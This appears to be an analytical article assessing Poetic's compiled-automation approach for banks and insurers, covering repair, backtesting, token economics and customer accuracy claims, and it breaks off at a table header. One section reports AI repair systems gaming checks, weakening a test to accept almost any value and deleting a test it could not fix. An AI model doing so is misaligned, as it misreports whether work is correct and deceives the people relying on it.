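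Compiled programs in the research papers had similar faults. *PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026) describes a system in which a model chooses from ready-made building blocks and fixed software assembles them. While developing it, Harikumar found that a request for a list sorted from highest to lowest could produce one sorted from lowest to highest, because the plan left out the direction and the sorting block used its default. The output had all the right columns, so it passed the check. Requiring plans to specify the direction solved the problem.

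The specification and code in Trooskens and colleagues' health insurer example don't seem to match. The specification requires the system to reject any body mass index outside the range from 10 to 100. The code printed beneath it checks that a blood-sugar reading is plausible but has no such check on body mass index. The example is only an illustration, and the check may be in another part of the program. If it is missing and a model misreads 27.5 as 275, the patient would look obese, and the code could approve the drug on that basis.

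Consistency does make such mistakes easier to deal with once somebody finds them. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) points out that any error in validated code is an ordinary programming error, which people can locate and correct. The bank could change one line to make the program count claims by customer instead of by card, then search its records for every refund the old line had approved. If an agent had missed the repeat claims only sometimes, the bank would have to review the cases one by one. Noticing the error is harder than fixing it, because a program that always gives the same answer provides no hint that the answer is wrong.

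### Where agents do better

The ten steps don't cover what to do if the customer is in hospital and her brother writes on her behalf, or if the shop has gone bankrupt and no letter will come. The program can at best recognise this and pass the case to a person, while a good agent could look up the bank's policy on relatives or find out who is handling the bankruptcy. Wagner accepts that improvising suits customer-support chat, where nobody knows what comes next, but thinks almost nothing else in a business is like that. She may be underestimating how often routine cases become unusual partway through.

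In *TraceCompiler*, El Yadouni and Li (2026) turned recordings of agents requesting money through the payment app Venmo into a fixed workflow, which reduced the number of calls to the apps from 34 to 11. They tested the workflow on each of three cases, each time building it from the other two. It passed every check in two cases. In the third, the recipient was in the phone's contacts but not among the user's Venmo friends. Neither of the other cases had included that situation, so the workflow stopped without requesting any money. Their system also refused to compile a task about a music playlist, because the recordings didn't show whether to add the songs or remove them.

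Stopping is right when money is involved, but somebody still has to finish the case. If a bank's program stops in 2% of disputes, the bank needs a small team of specialists, but if it stops in 30%, the bank has automated only the easy cases. An agent could take many of the cases the program can't finish. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the compiled code did best with an agent as a backup.

Agents can also work around a bad procedure. Schabert and Peters tested a system that gave models one step of a procedure at a time, so that they couldn't choose their own route. The smallest model became more accurate, but the three more capable ones lost 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points. A model can look ahead and make up for a mistake in a procedure only if it has the whole procedure. Compiled code has even less room to do this than a model given one step at a time. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled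 Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in translating old programs into a newer language. Fixed steps improved the worst results, but a model that chose its own steps was more likely to produce a program that ran.

The contrast between agents and code is also less sharp than Wagner's sandwich comparison suggests, because current agents write code. Harikumar mentions smolagents, a toolkit from the AI company Hugging Face whose agents act by writing and running Python programs with loops and conditions. Given 1,000 disputes, such an agent could write a script that refunds the simple cases, run it in seconds and use its tokens on the rest.

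A bank could then save the script, have its experts check it and run it again the next day, which is roughly what Poetic does. If the agent writes a new script every morning, the bank loses most of the benefit of determinism, since Tuesday's script may count earlier claims differently from Monday's. Poetic can therefore improve on a good coding agent mainly by recording the rules that people keep in their heads, testing each version of the code and keeping it unchanged until there is a reason to replace it.

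## How the software is repaired and its rules tested when things change

Older automation broke when buttons moved or columns were renamed. Poetic's software repairs itself after such changes, which the company calls self-healing. Wagner says that when something changes, AI checks the goal in the English document and rewrites the code that no longer works. The system tests the new version "against the objective" and then runs it until the next change.

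Poetic hasn't published what those tests contain or how the system detects a change. Detecting changes may be the harder problem, because many of them don't stop the code from running.

### Changes that break the code and changes that don't

Suppose the bank with the $40 dispute updates its payments system and renames the field "card type" to "card product". The code looks for "card type", finds nothing and stops with an error. This kind of failure is convenient because the error immediately identifies the line that failed, and the English document explains what that line was for.

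For repair to work, the code must make its failures obvious. In *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a model write small programs that read live websites. They banned code that catches an error and carries on. Their system began a repair when a program crashed, returned nothing or gave an obviously invalid answer.

Some changes to a screen or file get past such checks. If a supplier starts writing the day before the month, the code reads a payment from 3 April as one from 4 March, and the customer may seem to have missed the deadline for reporting it. The code would crash only on dates after the 12th, since there is no thirteenth month.

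A new law or policy doesn't cause an error. If the deadline for reporting a payment moves from 60 days to 90, the old code keeps treating a claim on day 61 as late, and its records look normal. Somebody has to know about the new deadline and change the English document. A model could help by reading regulators' notices and the bank's policy updates every night and flagging the lines they affect, but Poetic hasn't said its system does this.

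The cases can also change. Fraudsters might discover that the bank refunds a customer's first claim under $50 without an investigation. They could then open hundreds of accounts and report one $49 payment from each. Every claim would pass every check, and the code would be working as intended.

The bank can see this fraud only by looking at many cases together. It could track how many claims arrive each week, how many are just below $50 and how many come from new accounts. A sudden rise would justify a closer look, though Christmas shopping might be the cause.

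Expert review could catch the fraud too. Wagner told theCUBE that experts keep giving feedback every day once a process is running. But a specialist has little reason to open a case that the code settled in a second without trouble, so the bank would need to send her a random sample of the quick refunds.

### How well automatic repair works

Researchers have mostly tested repair on broken interfaces, with fairly good results. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, about 5% of the programs needed repair, and the system restored every one they observed. Those programs only looked up information such as weather and share prices, which is easier than working through a bank's internal software.

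*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) describes tests in which a model's tools had changed. Repair fixed 19 of the 22 resulting failures on one benchmark and 33 of 45 on another. Repair started only when a check found that the model's request to a tool was invalid or incomplete, so a valid request for the wrong thing went through. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026) reports that a website-testing agent recovered from 67% of the errors that would have stopped a fixed script.

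*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) describes the design closest to Poetic's. The system stores each process as a mixture of English and code, with checks before and after each step. If a check fails, a model follows the English version of that step until the system repairs the code. A step that repeatedly needs repair goes back to English. This is a sensible way to handle a screen that changes every few weeks, although each run then uses tokens.

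On a benchmark of website tasks, repair fixed 72.9% of the failures that occurred when the system reused its processes. The rate at which repairs broke something that used to work was 4.2%, compared with 15% to 17% for rival methods. The researchers also ran processes learned on one version of GitLab, a site where programmers store code, on two later versions. The success rates were within two percentage points of those for processes learned directly on the later versions, while the rival methods lost more than ten points.

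Today's best models would probably do better than these numbers, but a bank should still expect to need a person to fix some failures. How many will depend on how often the software breaks. *Agentic Compilation* argues that major redesigns happen only once or twice a year, and that cosmetic changes rarely break code that identifies a button by its function instead of its position. Even at that rate, a process that uses ten systems would face 10 to 20 redesigns a year.

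### Repairs that pass the tests and are still wrong

Suppose the bank's new payments screen replaces the field "amount" with two fields, "authorised amount" and "settled amount". An American restaurant usually authorises a card for the price of the meal and adds the tip when it settles the payment. The AI picks the authorised amount, tests the code on the $40 dispute and gets the right answer, because both fields show $40. A week later a customer disputes a $54 dinner that the restaurant had authorised for $45. Because the code uses the authorised amount, it treats the payment as under $50 and refunds it without an investigation.

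This problem is old in software repair. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) describes a manual check of 31 patches that GPT-4o wrote for crashes in the Linux operating system. All 31 prevented the crash, but 14 did nothing else useful and were wrong. GPT-4o is now an old model, and wrong patches are less common in ordinary software. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three repair systems in which an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed their tests were incorrect, which is still a lot if a patch decides who gets a refund.

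A system can also pass its tests by making them easier. Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, followed an AI system for 126 days as it wrote and repaired automatic tests for a business application. By the end, all the tests passed in seven of the ten groups. But in one of the seven, the system had replaced a check that a value was exactly 5 with one that would accept almost any value, and in another it had deleted a test it couldn't fix. Lee counts only five groups as properly repaired, and wants a person to review any change that weakens or removes a check.

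Poetic's system could make a similar mistake if the date field disappeared from a screen and the AI dropped the deadline check to get the code running again. The test "against the objective" might not catch this, because the new code would pass if the objective was to settle the dispute.

More rounds of testing don't necessarily improve a repair. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) found that letting a model revise its patches against tests may solve a few more problems, but also produces more patches that pass the tests without fixing the fault. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, therefore separate the tests a system sees during a repair from those held back until afterwards. They also warn that a model that misunderstands a problem may write a test that repeats the misunderstanding.

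A bank has plenty of old payments to use as held-back tests. It could look up 200 of them through the new screen and compare the amounts with those the old code recorded. If a few were restaurant bills, the comparison would expose the wrong field. Rerunning old cases from saved data wouldn't expose it, because the saved data bypasses the new screen.

### Who approves a repair

Poetic hasn't said who approves a repair before it goes live, or whether anyone does. Its website says that AI maintains the automations and that a permanent log of every action stays in the customer's own system. A bank can use that log to trace a bad repair, but only after it goes live. Forge's engineers run the rollout of the automations they build, so they may review repairs too, but the company's job advertisement doesn't mention this. The Next Web called the company's disclosures "thin", which is fair on this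 point.

*Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) offers a reasonable model. Its repair cycle includes an approval stage between planning a fix and carrying it out, where a written policy determines whether a person must confirm. A bank could let the software fix a renamed field overnight without a signature, provided the old payments still matched, but require one for any fix that changed a decision. Requiring a signature for every fix would be safer, but it would leave cases waiting overnight and remove much of the benefit of self-repair. Regulators' audit requirements may also limit how much a bank can leave to the software.

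The restaurant mistake would look like a renamed field, so the policy needs to depend on the test results, not on how the AI describes its own repair.

### Backtests and shadow runs

Banks also change rules on purpose, and Wagner thinks Poetic makes this much safer. Because the system records every step of every case, a customer can backtest a changed rule by running it on past cases and comparing the results with what happened. A customer can also do a shadow run, in which the old and new versions both process incoming cases but only the old version's decisions take effect.

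Wagner's example is "What if we approved every dispute under $25?" She writes that once the software has run for some months, a customer can get the answer in minutes. On theCUBE she gave another example, doubling the period a review covers. Poetic says it retains none of its customers' data, so these tests presumably use records in the customer's own systems.

A backtest is quick, but it can use only the data the bank saved, and only what the bank knew at the time. If the old code fetched six months of transactions and the new rule needs twelve, the saved cases lack the other six months. If the bank fetches those months now, it has to leave out anything it learned after the original decision, such as that it later closed the account for fraud. A shadow run avoids both problems because it works on new cases, but it takes weeks or months instead of minutes.

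### Testing the $25 question

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a bank investigates every dispute, however small. Each year it receives 20,000 disputes under $25, averaging $15, and denies 4,000 of them. Each investigation costs $10.

According to the backtest, approving everything would add 4,000 refunds, which would cost the bank $60,000. It would save $200,000 on investigations, so the bank seems to gain $140,000 a year from the change.

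Then customers learn that the bank always refunds small claims. Some had real complaints but never thought $15 was worth the trouble. Others regret a purchase or want the money. If disputes double, the bank pays another $300,000.

| | Today | Backtest | If disputes double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes a year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Refunds | $240,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Investigations | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
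| Total cost | $440,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |

The bank now loses $160,000 a year on a change that looked profitable in the backtest. It would break even if disputes rose by about 47%. The true increase might be only 10%, and the change would then still be profitable, but the bank can't determine the increase from past cases. The average claim would probably rise too, since dishonest customers could claim $24 as easily as $15.

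A shadow run would give the same misleading result as the backtest, because customers would still be getting the old rule's decisions and would have no reason to file more disputes.

Backtests also can't show what would have happened if the bank had decided a case the other way. For a denied $15 claim, the bank knows the size of the refund but not whether the customer would have come back with another claim. Insurers know much less about the cases they refused. If an insurer has always refused houses with roofs more than 20 years old, a backtest of covering them can count the applications and add up the premiums, but the insurer has no claims from houses it never insured. Similarly, a lender doesn't know which of the people it turned down would have repaid.

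El Hattami and colleagues acknowledge these limits in their own system, which replays past cases to decide when to turn a step into code or back into English. The replay uses only cases with known outcomes and doesn't simulate how a change would affect later cases, so they don't treat it as a guarantee.

Wagner is right that "when impact is entirely known, there is little risk", but a backtest shows only what the new rule would have done to old cases if everybody had behaved as they did under the old rule. That isn't enough for a rule about who gets money, but it is enough for changes that customers can't notice or profit from, such as fetching the payment history earlier or sending unclear cases to a different team.

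For a rule like that, the bank needs a live trial. It could approve small disputes automatically for a random tenth of its customers and compare how often they file disputes with how often other customers do. If disputes doubled in that group, the bank would lose about $16,000 over a year, instead of the $160,000 it would lose if the rule covered everyone. Poetic's software should be good at running this trial, since code can apply two rules to two groups without mixing them up. But the trial might underestimate the rise in disputes, because word of an easy refund spreads faster when everyone can get one.

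## How many tokens the approach saves

Poetic made three different claims about tokens in the two days after its launch. In its press release, the company promised "near-tokenless execution" at a fraction of the cost of agents. Wagner claimed "100x less token usage" in an essay published the same day. The next day, she told theCUBE that the system used a tenth of the tokens of a traditional agent, and later in the interview that it used almost none when it ran.

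Poetic hasn't published a measurement to support any of these claims. It hasn't named the agent or the task it used for comparison, or said whether it counts the tokens that go into writing and repairing the code. Poetic's website has figures on quality and volume but none on tokens, and Kleiner Perkins repeats the press release's phrase without adding a number. Executives at SoFi and AIG vouch for the product's quality in Poetic's publicity but don't mention tokens.

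The figures of a tenth and a hundredth could both describe the same system if one covers all token use and the other covers only the daily runs.

### Why agents use so many tokens

Oz points out in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* that an agent's bill grows with the square of the session's length, because the agent rereads the session at every step. For example, an agent might settle a card dispute in ten steps, starting with 11,000 tokens of instructions and adding 4,000 at each step, mostly from a record it has fetched. It would read 11,000 tokens at the first step, 15,000 at the second and 47,000 at the tenth, for a total of 290,000 across all ten steps. If it also wrote 1,000 tokens at each step, the case would take 300,000 tokens. A case with twenty steps would take a million, more than three times as many.

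### A year of disputes

If an agent uses *a* tokens on each case and handles *N* cases a year, its total is simply N × a. Compiled software needs a longer formula:

```
agent    = N × a
compiled = B + N × r + M × R
```

B is the number of tokens it takes to learn the procedure and write the code, and r is the number each case still needs, for example to read a customer's message. M is the number of repairs in the year, and R is the number of tokens per repair.

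The numbers in this example are invented. A bank has 100,000 disputes a year, and an agent uses 300,000 tokens on each, or 30 billion in total. The compiled system uses 2 billion tokens on the build, 300 million on the disputes (3,000 each) and 600 million on 12 repairs (50 million each), or 2.9 billion in total.

Each run therefore uses a hundredth of the agent's tokens, but the total for the year is about a tenth of the agent's. Wagner may have meant this distinction, but she hasn't said so, and her two figures could just as well be loose estimates.

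The saving depends heavily on how many cases there are:

| Disputes a year | Agent's tokens | Compiled system's tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.5 billion | 2.6 billion | Agent uses fewer |
| 100,000 | 30 billion | 2.9 billion | Compiled uses 10 times fewer |
| 1,000,000 | 300 billion | 5.6 billion | Compiled uses 54 times fewer |

The two systems use the same number of tokens at about 8,750 disputes, which is the 2.6 billion tokens for the build and repairs divided by the 297,000 saved on each case. In the second year the bank doesn't repeat the build, so the compiled system uses 900 million tokens for 100,000 disputes, and the agent uses 33 times as many. The saving stays below a hundredfold however many cases there are.

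Exceptions reduce the token saving quickly. If the code can't finish 5% of the disputes and passes them to an agent, those 5,000 cases use another 1.5 billion tokens, and the first-year saving falls from 10 times to about 7 times.

The number of tokens needed for the build is the least certain figure here. Poetic hasn't given one, and the estimate of two billion may be far too high or too low. For scale, *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) drew on tests of agents that used 5.5 billion tokens in total.

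Published experiments suggest that a hundredfold saving per run is possible but high. In Chen and colleagues' smartphone tests, compiled code used about 23 times fewer tokens per task than the agent, but less than 5 times fewer when it had the agent as a backup.

### What the saving is worth in dollars

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which announces one of the strongest models on sale, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Poetic may use other models, so these prices give only a rough idea of its bill.

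At these prices, the agent costs $2.72 per dispute, with $2.32 for reading 290,000 tokens and $0.40 for writing 10,000. That is $272,000 a year. The compiled system costs about $26,000 a year if it reads and writes tokens in the same proportions.

Prompt caching reduces both bills. The model's provider stores its work on text that the model has just read, and charges much less when the same text comes back. For Fable 5.2 the price of rereading is $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal price. Only 47,000 of the agent's 290,000 tokens are new to it, so the cost of a dispute falls to about $0.82. (This ignores any fee for storing the text.)

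| | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | $272,000 | $82,000 |
| Compiled system | $26,000 | $10,000 |

The last figure assumes that caching helps with the build and repairs but not with the short model calls in each case. Caching doesn't change the number of tokens, so Poetic could still truthfully claim to use ten times fewer. But with caching, the bank saves $72,000 a year instead of $246,000.

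Using a cheaper model also narrows the gap. Oz lists Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. An agent using it would cost $34,000 a year even without caching. The bank would have to check that the smaller model was good enough, since mistakes in 5% of $40 disputes would send $200,000 a year to the wrong party.

That is a lot more than the saving on tokens, and so is the cost of staff. If an investigation by a person costs $10, as in the earlier example, 100,000 of them cost $1 million. An agent and a compiled system would both save most of that money, provided they got the decisions right. The same is true of longer processes. A case that takes a person five hours might use ten times as many tokens, or about $8 worth with caching, but the person's time would cost far more. Poetic's accuracy should therefore matter more to most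 banks than its use of tokens.

### The people that a token count leaves out

A count of tokens leaves out the weeks that Poetic's engineers spend at a customer's offices. If three engineers spend eight weeks on the disputes process and each costs $5,000 a week, their work costs $120,000. The saving on tokens would cover this in about six months without caching, or about 20 months with it. The $120,000 excludes the time the bank's own experts spend correcting the results.

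Poetic doesn't publish its prices, so it isn't clear how much of this work customers pay for directly. A company could pay a tenth as much for tokens and still have a higher total bill.

But an agent also needs people to tell it about the bank's unwritten $50 limit, connect it to the payments system and check its decisions. Much of the engineers' work would be needed to automate the process by any method, so only the extra effort of compiling and testing the code should count against the saving on tokens.

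### Agents that write and keep their own code

The saving also depends on how wasteful the agent is, and agents have become less wasteful. In November 2025 Anthropic described two common ways agents waste tokens when they use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software.

First, an agent often reads a description of every tool it could use before it starts work. In AIMultiple's example, 1,000 tools with 150-token descriptions take up 150,000 tokens before the agent has read the user's request. Second, all the data the agent moves passes through the model. To copy the transcript of a two-hour meeting from Google Drive into Salesforce, a program for managing customers, the model reads the transcript and then writes it all out again, which can add 50,000 tokens.

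Anthropic suggested that the agent write a short program instead. The agent looks up only the tools it needs, and the program copies the transcript without showing it to the model. In Anthropic's example, this cuts token use by 98.7%, from 150,000 to 2,000.

That is a 75-fold saving by an agent, close to Wagner's hundredfold, though it is only an illustration. Willison (2025) thought the idea sensible but noted that Anthropic hadn't published any code for trying it.

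Anthropic has measured a simpler fix, in which the agent searches for tools when it needs them. According to the newsletter adilghazali, this cut the tokens used before any work began from about 77,000 to 8,700. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4, now an old model, rose from 49% to 74% on a test of tool use. This result fits well with Wagner's view that less improvising means fewer mistakes.

Like Poetic's system, an agent that saved its program for the bank's disputes and reused it would use many tokens at the start and few for each case. Compared with such an agent, Poetic might save hardly any tokens. But Anthropic warns that a company has to run saved programs in a secure, closed-off environment and monitor what they do.

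### The argument over token spending

Poetic launched as many companies were reconsidering their spending on AI. Some had encouraged employees to use as many tokens as possible, a practice known as tokenmaxxing, and had ranked the heaviest users on leaderboards. Around the same time, AI companies were moving from subscriptions to charging by the token. The Information reported that many firms were struggling with Anthropic's switch.

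Uber, which had its own leaderboards, became the best-known case. In April 2026 its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that the company had already used up its AI budget for the year, mostly through coding tools such as Claude Code. Still, Tech Newsday's *Uber’s AI coding push is blowing past budgets as usage surges* (2026) reported that Uber's own agent was writing about 1,800 code changes a week without human help.

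Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that he couldn't link token use to more useful features for customers, Quartz (2026) reported. He also expected Uber to start weighing the cost of tokens against the cost of hiring engineers, according to the IET, a British engineering institution.

Uber then capped spending on coding agents at $1,500 a month, according to Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget*. If that cap applied to each of Uber's roughly 5,000 engineers, the company could still spend $90 million a year.

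By August, Naga was much more positive. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, reports that four times as many Uber employees were using the most advanced AI tools, while the cost per token had fallen. Naga credited better prompt caching, a change of default model and showing engineers what they were spending. He wrote that Uber hadn't achieved this by restricting access, which is hard to reconcile with the monthly limit. He also didn't say whether Uber's computing use had risen or fallen, so the total bill may well have gone up.

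Uber's doubts are weak support for Poetic's design, although Kleiner Perkins cites them in its favor. Uber's engineers were using agents to write software, which Wagner herself thinks agents should do, so their overspending is little evidence of whether a bank should use an agent to settle disputes. Uber also lowered its cost per token with caching and a different choice of model, both of which make an ordinary agent cheaper to run.

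### Return on tokens

Wagner calls tokenmaxxing a mass delusion. She describes a typical meeting in which the head of a company's AI team reports spending $50 million on tokens and creating 3,000 new agents, and everyone claps. When she asks how accurate the fraud agent is, the answer is about 50%, compared with 99% for people. She doesn't name the company, and she is selling the alternative, but others were making similar complaints. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI sells tokens and has invested in Poetic, said on CNBC that customers' worries about waste had become a "huge issue".

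In place of token counts, Wagner proposes a measure she calls return on tokens:

```
return on tokens = (value of output − cost of tokens) / cost of tokens × 100
```

Return on tokens is a better measure than a leaderboard because it accounts for what the tokens produced. But maximising it can lead a company to make bad decisions. With caching, the tokens for the bank's 100,000 disputes cost $82,000 for the agent and $10,000 for the compiled system. If automating the disputes is worth the $1 million that investigators would have cost, the return on tokens is about 1,120% for the agent and 9,900% for the compiled system.

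The bank gains $990,000 from the compiled system and $918,000 from the agent, a difference of only 8%, even though the formula makes the compiled system look almost nine times better. The formula also leaves out the $120,000 cost of the engineers. Subtracting that reduces the gain from the compiled system to $870,000, less than the gain from the agent, though the agent would have some setup costs too.

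The value of the output is the harder half of the formula to estimate. A bank can estimate it for disputes because the bank knows how many it handles and what each one costs. Uber couldn't estimate the value of its new features, so a formula wouldn't have helped.

### Do the tokens pay?

Companies have kept buying more tokens as the price has dropped. Rogelberg cites research by the consulting firm Bain, which found that the cost of a token halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens consumed grew by 450%. Together, those changes raised spending to about 2.75 times its earlier level. Eric Glyman, who runs the corporate card company Ramp, said on TBPN in July that his customers' spending on tokens had grown 21-fold in a year.

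Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. It could apply to Poetic's customers too. A bank that can automate disputes cheaply may then automate ten other processes, and its total token bill could rise even if each process uses a tenth as many tokens.

Higher spending on tokens doesn't show that they are worth the money. Stanford professor Christopher Potts studies what he calls "tokenflation", the possibility that token use is growing faster than the value it produces. He discussed it in TWIML AI's *Do AI Tokenomics Matter More Than Model Benchmarks?* (2026).

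The best survey evidence is mixed. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Only 37% said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, even though more large companies were using agents widely. About 6% said the effect was significant and accounted for at least 5% of profit.

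These numbers fit Wagner's complaint, but they don't support her explanation that agents are the wrong design for most work, because the survey didn't compare agents with compiled software. Wagner also mentions another explanation, that companies haven't yet learned to use AI or reorganised around it, and she accepts that some young startups seem to get a lot from their tokens. The survey gives this second explanation some support, since the organisations that gained most had redesigned their work instead of adding AI to the old way of doing it. Poetic also redesigns its customers' processes, so some of its results may come from the redesign and not from compiling.

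In the same survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, and 32% said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build its own with coding agents. Only about 20% said that running costs, including tokens, had limited their use of AI. Saving tokens is therefore a selling point for some companies, but running costs don't seem to limit most companies' use of AI.

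### When it pays to use more

Some work gets better when a model spends longer on it. Fortune describes agents from the company Detail.dev that search a customer's code for three or four hours and find bugs that a five-minute review misses. The example comes from a startup that sells Detail.dev its tokens, but the reasoning is sound, since one serious bug can cost much more than a few hours of computing.

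Encouraging people to use tokens can also work on a small scale. In a talk published by IT Revolution, a speaker describes a company event that rewarded token use, where staff who don't normally program, including executive assistants, helped build software. The event used 102 million tokens and led to more than 3,000 updates to live software. At Fable 5.2's prices, the tokens would have cost at most about $4,000, and even a few useful updates would have covered that cost.

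A bank can apply the same reasoning to each case. An extra million tokens costs about $9 without caching. If a customer disputes a $50,000 transfer, the extra tokens are worth buying if they prevent a wrong decision more than once in about 5,500 cases. For a $40 dispute, they would have to prevent one in about every four cases. The bank should probably use code to settle the $40 disputes and have an agent, or a person with an agent's help, spend as long as it takes on the $50,000 ones.

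## What Poetic does at SoFi, Chime and AIG, and how accurate it is

Poetic has published results for three named customers. It claims about 99% quality on fraud investigations at SoFi and on a long insurance process at AIG, and it reports 500,000 disputes at Chime. These figures all come from Poetic, its investors or its customers' executives, none of whom has explained how they were measured.

### SoFi's locked accounts

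Suppose a SoFi customer buys a new phone, logs in from a city she is visiting and sends $900 to a landlord she has never paid before. Fraud-detection software finds the combination suspicious and locks her account. An investigator might then do the following:

1. Read the alert and see what set it off.
2. Look up recent logins and any changes to her phone number, email address or password.
3. Compare the payment with her earlier ones and check where the money in the account came from.
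4. Look for links to accounts with a history of fraud, such as a shared device or address.
5. Ask her for identification or an explanation if the records don't settle the matter.
6. Unlock the account, keep it locked or close it, and write down why.

These steps are only an illustration, but SoFi's job advertisement *Fraud Investigator (Money) REMOTE* describes similar work on deposit accounts. The job also includes recommending ways to prevent fraud, which Poetic doesn't claim to do.

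In its press release, Poetic claims to have reached "99%+ quality" on SoFi's fraud investigations in five weeks. SoFi's chief executive, Anthony Noto, says in the same release that Poetic was soon running "many of our fraud processes end-to-end", that quality improved, and that "auto-decisioning" now gives customers their access back "right away, instead of days". Auto-decisioning normally means that software makes the decision without needing an employee's approval. So Poetic's software seems to carry out step 6 as well as the steps before it, at least in some cases.

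Getting an account back in minutes helps someone whose rent is due, but a bank could restore everyone's access immediately by not investigating fraud. Judging the change also requires knowing how many thieves regained access, and Noto gave no figure for that or for SoFi's fraud losses.

Five weeks is also too short to learn the outcome of many decisions, because some victims notice a theft only when they read their next statement. On new cases, SoFi could mostly check whether its experts agreed with the software. Old cases with known outcomes would have been a better test, but Poetic hasn't said whether SoFi used them.

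Noto's word "many" also matters, because 99% is much less impressive if the software decides only the easiest 6,000 of 10,000 cases and passes the rest to people. Poetic hasn't published the share it passes on.

SoFi also seems to have wanted people to do this kind of work at least until early 2026. One undated advertisement is for a *Lending Senior Fraud Specialist* to investigate fraud across several products, and another, for a *Senior Manager, Fraud Investigations*, stayed online until 4 March 2026. It is unclear from the advertisements whether SoFi would have hired more people without Poetic.

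SoFi also has its own fraud technology. SoFi Tech Solutions, which sells software to other financial companies, offers an AI system that judges the risk of payments in real time. Poetic's software investigates alarms like the ones this system raises. If SoFi uses the system on its own accounts, the two will affect each other's results. False alarms are probably the easiest cases to investigate, so if a better detector raised fewer of them, Poetic's accuracy could fall even though its software hadn't changed.

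### Chime's half a million disputes

Chime's disputes are presumably much like the $40 one. Hall's *How to Automate Payment Disputes and Chargebacks with AI* (2026) promotes Lorikeet, a company that sells AI for handling disputes. In the process Hall describes, an AI agent talks to the customer and gathers the evidence, ordinary code calculates the legal deadlines, and a person or a set of bank-approved rules makes the decision.

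Poetic's website says 500,000 disputes have been "handled through Poetic-supported workflows", but doesn't make clear how much of the work the software does. It might take a dispute from the first message to the refund, or it might only fetch the payment records and leave the rest to a Chime employee. The website gives no error rate or dates for these disputes, and neither the website nor the press release quotes anyone from Chime.

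Half a million disputes over a year would be about 1,400 a day, far more than a trial would involve. In an undated job advertisement, Forge, as Poetic was then called, also claimed "over half a million production runs" for all its customers together. If the two counts are from about the same time, Chime's disputes may make up most of the work the software had done by then. But the similarity could be a coincidence, since companies like to announce round numbers.

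Chime buys AI from several other companies. According to Decagon's *Chime scales member support with AI-powered automation*, Decagon's AI customer-service agents resolve 70% of chats and calls. In an interview that OpenAI published, Chime's marketing chief describes using AI for much of the marketing department's work. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports that Chime uses Anthropic's Claude models to summarize customer calls. If Chime's costs fall or its customers get happier, it will be hard to tell which supplier's AI was responsible.

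AWS claims in its case study that the summaries save 18 seconds per call, more than 250,000 hours a year, and about $700,000 a year. Saving 250,000 hours at 18 seconds per call would take 50 million calls a year. And $700,000 divided by 250,000 hours is $2.80 an hour, far less than it costs to employ anyone in an American call centre. At least one of the numbers is probably wrong or doesn't measure what it seems to. A startup's figures deserve at least as much suspicion as these, which come from a large company writing about a named customer.

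### AIG's broker quotes

Businesses usually buy insurance through a broker, who asks several insurers for quotes. The Next Web reported that Poetic processes broker quotes for AIG. Poetic describes the work more vaguely, as a complex process that takes hours and used to need a lot of manual work.

If The Next Web is right, a typical case might start when a broker emails AIG about a chain of 40 restaurants. The broker attaches an application form, a spreadsheet of buildings and a list of the chain's insurance claims from the past five years. An AIG employee copies the details into several systems, notices that three buildings have no construction date, and asks the broker for the missing dates. The employee also checks whether AIG already insures the chain and which of its policies would suit a restaurant. A pricing program then calculates a suggested premium. An underwriter decides whether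 to insure the chain and on what terms, and the quote goes back to the broker.

Most of the hours probably go into the work before the underwriter's decision. That would make the job a good fit for Poetic, although "processing broker quotes" could also mean more routine work, such as entering accepted quotes into the system that issues policies.

On Poetic's website, AIG's executive chairman, Peter Zaffino, credits the startup with "99%+ quality outcomes on multi-hour processes". He attributes them to "sophisticated technology and process reengineering", so some of the improvement may come from AIG changing how it does the work. He says only that Wagner and her team have the "potential" to redefine how companies manage complex work.

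Poetic hasn't published a result for any underwriting decision. The Next Web's headline was about automating underwriting, and Wagner told TBPN that Poetic's work includes underwriting, but that can mean preparing a file for an underwriter. So although Poetic seems to make fraud decisions at SoFi, nobody has shown it deciding whom to insure.

AIG's other AI tools also seem to stop short of making underwriting decisions. Nexairi Mentis, an anonymous website and a weak source, describes an internal tool called AIG Assist that extracts data from brokers' submissions, summarizes policy histories and flags inconsistencies, then leaves the decision to the underwriter. The site also describes agents that screen risks in a deal with Palantir and the broker Amwins. It isn't public whether Poetic has any part in AIG Assist.

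A 99% score is easy to understand when the software prepares information for underwriters, but hard to define when it makes the underwriting decision. If the software copies a construction date into the wrong box, anyone can find the mistake by checking the broker's spreadsheet. An underwriting decision can't be checked that way. AIG might insure the restaurants and pay for a kitchen fire the next month, but that doesn't prove the decision was wrong, because insurers expect some fires. It would take years of claims on many policies to find out whether the software was choosing well.

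### The claims don't match

Poetic's figures differ depending on where one reads them:

| | Poetic's press release, 10 June | Poetic's website, 13 June | The Next Web |
|---|---|---|---|
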